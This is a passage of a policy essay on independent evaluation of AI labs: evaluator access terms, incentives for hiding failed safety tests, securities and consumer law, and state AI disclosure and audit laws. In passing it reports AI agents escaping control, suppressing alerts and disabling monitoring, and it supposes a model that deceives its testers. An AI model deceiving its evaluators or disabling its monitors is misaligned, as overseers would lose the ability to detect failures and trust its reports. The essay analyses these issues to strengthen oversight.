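| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of an internal risk team | Relevant code, data, training records and model versions | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
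| Staff interviews | Staff can share information as with a colleague, with three exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI selects | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories defined beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the owner can keep out entirely | No finding as a whole | Staff statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Any result about a model OpenAI hasn't released |
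| What the evaluator can say about gaps | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce can appeal a redaction or refusal to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report.

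At least a few people with authority over OpenAI will therefore see everything Transluce found. Customers may see much less, because almost anything an evaluator learns inside a company could count as "other non-public information". Transluce's best protection is its right to report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined to provide. Readers who know that OpenAI refused a request have a reason for suspicion that they would not have if the evidence were missing without explanation.

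The ban on publishing results about unreleased models allows a more familiar kind of selection. Suppose Larkfield has two new models, one of which deceives its testers, and releases only the other. An evaluator under Transluce's terms could then publish a true and favourable report on the released model but nothing about the deceptive one. Customers might not mind, since they would not be using the deceptive model, but Larkfield could still be using it to write code or train later models, and the public would have no warning.

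OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because an unfavourable record will often also contain a trade secret, and OpenAI decides which is the reason for withholding it.

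### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

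Such a rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team, and a published safety report needs better support than a casual remark. The rule also makes each refusal visible, so refusing has some downside for OpenAI. But if Apollo can't describe what the employee said, readers won't know whether OpenAI refused to confirm a serious failure or a harmless technical detail.

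OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo meets probably matters more. Apollo can suggest names, but OpenAI decides who is on the list. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Limiting whom an evaluator can interview could make it much less likely to hear about a failed test. As a rough calculation, suppose 20 of Larkfield's employees know about the test, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator who can talk to anyone. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is 88%. If Larkfield lets the evaluator meet only three of the 20, the chance falls to 27%, and if Larkfield instead picks three employees who don't know about the test, it falls to zero.

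Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She also points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. An evaluator who reads those messages can learn about tests they didn't know to ask about.

### The dispute over Altman's promise

Critics compare these terms with the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each assessor different terms. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments,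 but welcomes the programme as a start because OpenAI began it voluntarily.

The harshest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They say that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for some form of improper information-sharing during an outside collaboration on safety.

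One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls that he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised far more. He says nobody had a good answer.

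People who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, but their main factual claim doesn't depend on their word, because Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is working towards it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

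The dismissals could also affect what evaluators hear, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know exactly what they're allowed to share may decide it's safest to tell outsiders as little as possible.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and to help establish good practice. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

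No standard binds the industry, as Anthropic also said in September, but OpenAI had proposals to draw on. That month, more than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October, METR published a proposal asking companies to allow private interviews with staff. The lack of an agreed standard better explains why terms differ between companies than why OpenAI's are narrower than its chief executive promised.

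### The White House Accord

In late September, the heads of leading AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document contains four safety measures. One is independent evaluation, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. No court can enforce the Accord, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

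The Accord requires independent reviewers but doesn't define "independent" or say how the reviews should work. Some auditors object to the missing definition, though they sell audits and a strict definition could bring them business. A company could apparently satisfy the Accord by choosing and paying the auditor, limiting the audit to one model and approving the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, lists services that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits.

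OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord. thezvi finds this plausible but thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. If thezvi is right on both points, the Accord requires much less than Altman had already promised.

### Which choices the owner keeps

If Larkfield gave METR the same access Anthropic does, the seven failures would be hard to hide. METR could look for them in internal records, ask the engineers who ran the tests, and publish what it found. Larkfield might be able to redact how a test worked, but METR could say if it thought the redaction was unjustified. This access takes away most of an owner's power to suppress a bad result after an evaluator has found it.

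The evaluator still has to find any failures. The Hugging Face investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to review, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team of six can't read everything a large AI company produces. Larkfield would also have no duty to list its tests, so METR could report the failures it found but might not be able to say how many tests Larkfield had run.

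On OpenAI's terms, Larkfield would have more ways to hide the failures without making a false statement. It could define the task to exclude weapon requests, or introduce the evaluator only to engineers who had worked on other tests. The evaluator couldn't report a failure it had no reason to ask about, though it could report the limits of its task and any of its requests that Larkfield refused, which might make a careful reader suspicious.

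Announcing the work beforehand gives outsiders some protection. Apollo has named the four claims it will assess and promised two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. If either report doesn't appear, outsiders will know it is missing. In this respect the announcement works like an entry in a test register, although Apollo and OpenAI haven't published pass marks for the claims.

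The protection covers only the agreements that a company announces. An owner can still try several evaluators in private and then announce the most agreeable one, or let a strict evaluator's contract run out. An owner can also delay a review's publication. METR says it published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Careful work may take that long, but an owner with a right to fix problems before publication could add more weeks, during which customers would have only the owner's account.

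All of these agreements let the company choose its evaluator. Factories in Gujarat lost that choice under the reform that made their auditors more honest. Even METR, which has the strongest rights of any evaluator here, has them because Anthropic offered them. Companies could make it easier for outsiders to see how they use this power by announcing every evaluation agreement when they sign it and giving the reason whenever one ends early. An evaluator that a company had dropped could then publish its own account of why, as a dismissed financial auditor can.

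## Making a misleading proof unprofitable

An owner that still chooses its evaluator may publish a complete record anyway if hiding failures would cost it more than it gains. An owner that knows its model is unsafe can treat a safety test as a lottery ticket. The ticket costs as much as the test, wins as often as the test wrongly passes an unsafe model, and pays whatever approval is worth. It is worth buying if

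false pass rate × value of approval > cost of the test

If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test and approval is worth $1 billion, each attempt is worth an average of $50 million, so any test that costs less will attract owners of unsafe models.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by applying, so it has no reason to apply. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, although the test hasn't changed.

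Bates and colleagues also estimated what a company would gain on average by entering a known placebo in trials that cost $50 million, under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
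| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The third rule lets a company rely on the better of two trials, and a placebo passes it 79 times as often as it passes the first rule. The third rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

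How much hidden retries help an unsafe owner depends on what each retry costs. If every attempt costs $60 million, ten attempts are no better than one, because each loses $10 million on average. But if a single $60 million payment covers ten private runs, the chance of at least one pass is 40%, by the best-of-k formula, and the expected payoff is $400 million. AI tests are usually like the second case because reruns are cheap, so a fee has to apply to every run.

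Another option is a stricter test. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) credits the economist Aleksey Tetenov with the idea of capping the false pass rate at the ratio of cost to profit. If a run costs $100 and approval is worth $1 billion, the cap is one in 10 million. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each run, the test would have to require six independent passes in a row to get below that cap. A safe model that passes each run 95% of the time would then fail the test about a quarter of the time.

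### Rewards that depend on the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose varying the reward as well as the test. A regulator offers a menu of reward rules. The owner picks one, pays to run the test, and receives a licence to earn profits up to a limit that depends on the result.

The regulator sets the profit limit by multiplying the cost of the test by an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model is unsafe. An unsafe model can get a high score by luck, but its chance of scoring 20 or more is at most one in 20. The limit for an unsafe model averages no more than its owner paid for the test, so the owner can't expect to make a net profit.

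Suppose a safe model passes a $10 million test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. The regulator gives a score of 20 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so an unsafe model averages 5% × 20 = 1. A pass lets the owner earn up to $200 million. The owner of an unsafe model can therefore expect at most 5% of that, or $10 million, which only covers the test, while the owner of a safe model can expect up to $190 million.

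An owner that wants a larger licence has to produce more evidence. Scores from independent runs are multiplied together, and the regulator can give partial credit so that one failure doesn't reduce the total to zero. In this example, a score of 19 for a pass and 1/19 for a failure also averages 1 for an unsafe model. Larkfield's three published passes would give a total of 6,859 and a licence to earn about $69 billion, while its full record of three passes and seven failures would give 1/130,321 and a licence to earn $77.

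The contract fails if the owner can choose which runs count. Under the first scoring rule, an unsafe owner that ran the test ten times and submitted one pass would have an average limit of $80 million, not $10 million. The regulator therefore still needs a register, or an examiner who sees every run.

A later paper, *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026), relaxes some of the original conditions by letting the owner see each result and stop at any time. It uses a running score whose average for an unsafe model is at most 1, however the owner decides when to stop. Stopping after a lucky streak brings no profit on average, because the earlier failures have already lowered the score.

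Chugg and colleagues also allow rewards in stages. An unsafe model's running score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a one in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. For a $10 million fee, a regulator could therefore allow $100 million of profit at a score of 20 and another $500 million at 100. The owner of an unsafe model could expect to make at most $5 million from each stage, so no more than the fee in total. An AI company could earn a limited release first and a wider one later.

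Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a company that chooses the size of its own trial. If its product falls short of the standard, the company either doesn't apply or picks the smallest trial allowed, so the regulator's minimum size matters a great deal. They also warn that a very strict standard can keep out good products that earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. Small AI developers could have the same problem.

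An owner could also be required to state in advance how good its product is. Many reward rules would encourage the owner to exaggerate, but *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) constructs contracts under which an honest claim earns the most on average.

These results rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies. Bates and colleagues assume that the owner can't secretly influence the outcome, but an AI company can train its model on similar questions. Ramdas assumes a verifiable experiment and calls strategic manipulation of data "arguably impossible to handle". The calculation also needs a reliable false pass rate, and few AI safety tests have one.

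The owner's attitude to risk matters too. Bates and colleagues show that a cautious owner of an unsafe model will still stay out, although some cautious owners of safe models may stay out as well. Their argument doesn't cover an owner who seeks risk. A company close to bankruptcy might pay for a 5% chance of survival even if it would lose money on average, because its creditors would bear most of the loss.

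Someone also has to limit the owner's profit, which is a lot to ask of a regulator. A large customer could do something similar through its own purchases. A ministry might start by using Larkfield's model in one office and expand the contract only as it accumulates results from tests it commissioned itself.

### Bonds, warranties and insurance

A bond puts the owner's money at risk after the test. Larkfield would deposit a sum and forfeit it if its model caused a specified harm within, say, two years.

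Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of causing that harm and a safe one has a 1% chance. Approval is again worth $1 billion, and the test costs $10 million and has a 5% false pass rate. To deter the owner of an unsafe model, the bond has to reduce the value of approval to $200 million, because a 5% chance at $200 million is worth the $10 million the test costs. The expected loss on the bond must therefore be $800 million. At a 30% chance of harm, that requires a deposit of about $2.7 billion. The owner of a safe model would expect to lose only $27 million of it, plus whatever it could have earned by investing the deposit elsewhere.

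If the unsafe model's chance of causing the harm were only one in 1,000, the deposit would have to be $800 billion, which hardly any company could raise. A similar problem arises with catastrophic harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If Larkfield is worth $5 billion, an accident that costs $5 billion and one that costs $500 billion are equally bad for its shareholders. Bonds therefore work best for harms that are fairly common, appear soon and are easy to trace to the model.

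A warranty needs no deposit. Larkfield would promise to compensate customers for certain losses, and the promise would cost more if its model were unsafe. But the victims of an AI accident may not be customers. If a model used by a hospital breaks into a stranger's network, the hospital's warranty doesn't compensate the stranger.

Insurance makes more money available to victims, but it can weaken the owner's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. The insurer can restore some of that incentive by charging riskier owners more or making them pay part of each claim. It can also ask Larkfield to disclose every safety test it has run. If Larkfield leaves out the seven failures, the insurer may be able to refuse a later claim. But insurers will struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and they can limit what they pay or exclude such disasters altogether.

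A bond could instead penalise concealment directly. Larkfield would sign a list of every run of certain tests and forfeit the deposit if anyone proved that a run was missing. The penalty would not depend on an accident happening first, but someone would have to discover the missing run.

### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty deters concealment if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from concealment

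If hiding the seven failures earns Larkfield $50 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. At 50%, it has to exceed only $100 million. An order to give back the $50 million would not be enough in either case. With a 10% chance of detection, Larkfield would still keep $45 million on average.

A legal limit on fines, such as the caps in Illinois's AI law, can therefore make deterrence impossible when the gain is large and detection is unlikely. Without a limit, judges may still hesitate to impose an enormous fine for one missing test. Improving detection avoids this problem and makes it less likely that one unlucky company is punished heavily while many others escape punishment for the same conduct.

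### Half-truths and silence in US law

Larkfield published nothing false, so whether it can be penalized depends on how the law treats a true statement that leaves something out. US law often forbids half-truths but is less strict about silence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceiving consumers. Under its 1983 policy statement, a "representation, omission or practice" is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers and matters to their decisions. Larkfield's system card could well qualify if customers took the three passes as a fair summary of its testing. The FTC's examples of deception also include selling hazardous products without adequate disclosure, so silence about a serious danger may be unlawful too.

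Investors are protected by a separate rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids false statements about important facts. It also forbids a company from leaving out important facts if the omission makes its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company does not violate this rule by staying silent on a subject unless its silence makes something it did say misleading.

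Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 an international body adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat to its business.

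The Court held unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even if another rule required the disclosure. They can still sue over a half-truth, and the Court gave the example of a seller who mentions two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might run through it. Larkfield's card resembles the seller's statement, while a company that published no safety results would look more like Macquarie.

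A company can still be liable for staying silent. Before selling shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, and investors can sue if the statement leaves out a fact that the rules require. The SEC can also enforce its own disclosure rules. In *Macquarie*, the Court did not decide when a statement omits enough to become a half-truth, so the case leaves open whether a selective system card counts as one.

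Owners may also present their conclusions as opinions, such as "we believe this model is safe to release". The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held in *Omnicare* that such an opinion in a registration statement is not misleading merely because the company knows a fact that points the other way. But Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can be liable if it didn't sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out important facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from it.

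By that standard, an owner could probably express confidence in a model that had failed one minor test out of 200. The owner would be at much greater risk if the model had failed seven tests out of ten, or if the owner had never tested for the danger in question.

These rules already apply to large AI developers with publicly traded shares, such as Microsoft and Alphabet. They will soon matter more to OpenAI, which Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described in August as preparing to sell shares to the public. If OpenAI's registration statement praised its safety testing but left out serious failures, investors might have a valid legal claim. But securities law protects investors, so the omitted failure has to be important to them. A failure that could delay a company's main product would probably qualify, but one that endangered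 a few customers of a minor product might not.

### California's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give the state details of every incident it knew about. No court has tested these allegations.

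OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

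The deception claim resembles a half-truth case, because the state objects to reassuring statements that left out contrary facts. The claim is more about how OpenAI described its precautions than about any published test score. But if the court accepts the argument, other states could try it against an owner that advertised the safety tests its model passed and hid the ones it failed.

The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky and to pay civil penalties. The penalties matter for deterrence because an owner that only has to return its profits can still gain from concealment if it is unlikely to be caught.

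The FTC is looking into similar questions. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI over recent safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The inquiry may end without an accusation.

Even an authority with legal powers may struggle to get a complete record. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Reuters reports that AI companies have often been weeks or months late in disclosing incidents in which their agents escaped control, and have sometimes disclosed them only after independent researchers discovered them.

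### Employees who know about a failed test

The employees who ran a hidden test are the people most likely to know about it. California has asked anyone with relevant information to contact the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

Suppose 12 people at Larkfield know about the seven failures, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is 22%, so the penalty has to exceed about $230 million to deter a $50 million gain. If better protection and a reward raise each person's chance to 10%, the 22% rises to 72%, and a $70 million penalty is enough.

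Whistleblower protection makes it unlawful for the company to punish someone for reporting. This helps, but a lawsuit over a dismissal can take years, and other AI companies may be reluctant to hire someone known for reporting an employer. OpenAI's recent dismissals may also have made employees warier.

A reward can make up for some of that risk. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays qualifying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. For a $100 million penalty, that is $10 million to $30 million. If an engineer thinks a report has a one in four chance of leading to such a penalty, the expected reward is $2.5 million to $7.5 million. That might persuade someone who would lose $1 million in pay and shares, but probably not someone who would lose $10 million.

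Rewards can encourage weak accusations, or tempt an employee to wait for a bigger violation when an early warning would have fixed the problem. A company can also respond to rewards by telling fewer people about its test results, which makes concealment easier and may make its safety work worse.

The reward also requires a violation. If Larkfield had no duty to mention the seven failures and its card was not a half-truth, the SEC would collect nothing, so the engineer would receive nothing. A signed statement that the card lists every test would solve this, because the engineer could then report a plain lie.

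### Whether liability makes owners publish less

If the law punishes half-truths more readily than silence, a cautious lawyer may advise Larkfield to publish nothing. Suppose that, compared with publishing nothing, Larkfield would earn $50 million more by publishing the three-pass card and $20 million less by publishing the full record. The chance of detection is again 10%.

| Penalty for a half-truth | Three passes only | Silence | Full record |
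|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$50 million | $0 | −$20 million |
| $300 million | +$20 million | $0 | −$20 million |
| $600 million | −$10 million | $0 | −$20 million |

The largest penalty stops Larkfield from misleading its customers, but Larkfield then publishes nothing instead of the full record. Customers lose little when a heavily selected card disappears, because it gave them little information. They lose more if honest owners also stop publishing for fear that a court will mistake an ordinary gap for deception.

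California's case gives owners some reason to worry that their candour could be used as evidence against them. The Associated Press reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a finding from an OpenAI research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

However, OpenAI published both findings after California subpoenaed it in September, so the threat of a lawsuit evidently did not deter it. One company under intense scrutiny is weak evidence about other companies, and OpenAI may have expected the findings to come out anyway.

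A legislature could make candour safer by reducing fines for failures that an owner reports promptly and in full, and raising them for failures it hides. It should probably leave victims' compensation alone, because an owner could otherwise publish a warning and escape responsibility for the harm. Lower fines would not persuade Larkfield to publish if it lost nothing by staying silent. Since *Macquarie* prevents investors from suing over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), lawmakers and regulators would have to specify which results an owner must publish and penalise it for leaving them out.

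## What the law requires owners to disclose and where compulsion meets its limits

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers report on the dangers of their models. If Larkfield were large enough for these laws to apply, it would have to publish a summary that it wrote itself, but not the record of its ten tests. The summary would have to include the results of some of its tests and could not be materially misleading.

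### The three state laws

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025, and New York and Illinois later adopted most of its wording. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) confirms. Its main duties apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

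Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. A system card that contains this information meets this requirement.

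If Larkfield's framework calls for the split-request weapon test, the summary must include the result. But Larkfield writes the framework, so it can leave that test out, run it anyway, and treat the failure as the result of an experiment that the duty doesn't cover. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of detail for the summary, such as requiring the number of runs or the pass mark.

The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A test for leaks of personal data would usually fall outside this definition.

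Developers must separately tell the state about critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The laws exclude deception in tests designed to elicit it. This avoids discouraging such tests, but the public learns of a failed test only if the developer includes it in the summary.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
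|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

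Published accounts of the New York law differ because the legislature rewrote it. Earlier drafts required an outside audit, but the final version dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the rewritten text, requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk. It also moved the start date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027, the date given in the state's published code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

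The Illinois law, SB 315, has no general start date in its text. Under the state's default rule, a bill that passes before June takes effect the following January. Both houses had passed SB 315 by 29 May, so LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists its effective date as 1 January 2027. During 2027, a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois won't require it to have a framework until 2028. Most developers will already have one because of California's law.

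### Misleading summaries and small fines

All three laws forbid a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This ban is probably their strongest protection against selective disclosure. It applies directly to safety claims, so the state doesn't have to show that an omission misled consumers or investors, as it might have to under the older law on half-truths.

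Larkfield's card would probably break this rule if the failures it left out bore on catastrophic risk. The laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Larkfield might sincerely believe that all seven failed tests were faulty, but it would also have to show that the belief was reasonable. An owner could show this much more easily if it had recorded its reasons for discarding a test before seeing the score.

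The penalties are too small to deter a profitable omission. With a 10% chance of detection, only a penalty of more than $500 million would deter Larkfield from hiding its failures. A court might count several violations, but California would need 500 at the maximum rate to reach that sum. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue over a violation.

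New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. This power could matter more than the law's fines, since the office could perhaps use it to require developers to list every test they begin. The office could try this without a new statute, though a developer might challenge the rule as going beyond what the legislature intended.

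### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers (DLA Piper, 2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its main section. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it doesn't list services that an auditor may not sell to its client. If "financial interest" means shares but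 not consulting fees, an auditor as dependent on its client as Arthur Andersen was on Enron could qualify.

A developer can replace a strict auditor the next year, as factories in Gujarat could before the reform. The Act doesn't require the developer to disclose this, or that it dismissed an auditor halfway through the work.

The auditor examines compliance and doesn't have to test the model or decide whether it is safe. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and receive a clean report. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks scored particularly badly on defining how much risk they would accept, so an auditor may often have no clear promise to check.

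Even so, a compliance audit could uncover Larkfield's failures. The auditor checks compliance with a section that contains both the duty to summarise results and the ban on misleading statements, so it would need to compare the transparency report with the internal test records. The Act gives it access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Larkfield might argue that records of exploratory tests outside its framework are not necessary. The auditor could reply that it can't tell whether a safety claim is misleading without seeing the evidence against it. The Act doesn't settle this dispute, and the audit's usefulness will largely depend on the answer.

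The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets, but they could slow an auditor that has to compare thousands of test records. Incident reporting falls under a different section, so the required audit doesn't cover whether a developer reported its incidents to the state.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest among its staff. The lead auditor signs it.

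The finished report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act gives both of them access to the report on request, but only "with redactions". The developer keeps the unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to obtain full reports sometimes, because it exempted any that reach the attorney general or the agency from freedom of information requests. The attorney general might get a full report through an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

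If the auditor sent the full report directly to the state, this difficulty would be removed. American food laboratories already send some results directly to the FDA. The report would still be exempt from public requests.

### Licensing the auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors, though it doesn't require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling audits of AI systems' compliance with California law to register as an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A registered auditor can't examine its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must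 describe the audit's scope, results and limitations.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier in which the state will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they show expertise in assessing AI risk. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company they assess may pay them at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state can suspend or remove an organization for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or other failures, so an auditor could lose its designation as well as a client.

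A provision on lawsuits gives companies the incentive to be audited. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage more audits, but also examiner shopping. The auditing organizations' annual reports to the state cover their methods, funding and governance, but need not list their audits or findings. Larkfield could commission three audits and rely on the best in court. A plaintiff might obtain the other two through the court's disclosure process, but customers choosing a model could not.

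An executive order Newsom issued on 18 September brought the deadline for the designation criteria forward to 1 May 2027. It also requested recommendations by 16 November on placing verification organizations inside AI companies and having them check developers' transparency reports and risk assessments. Such a requirement would cover much of what current California laws leave to the owner, though the owner might still choose the organization.

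Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### The objection that audits are subjective

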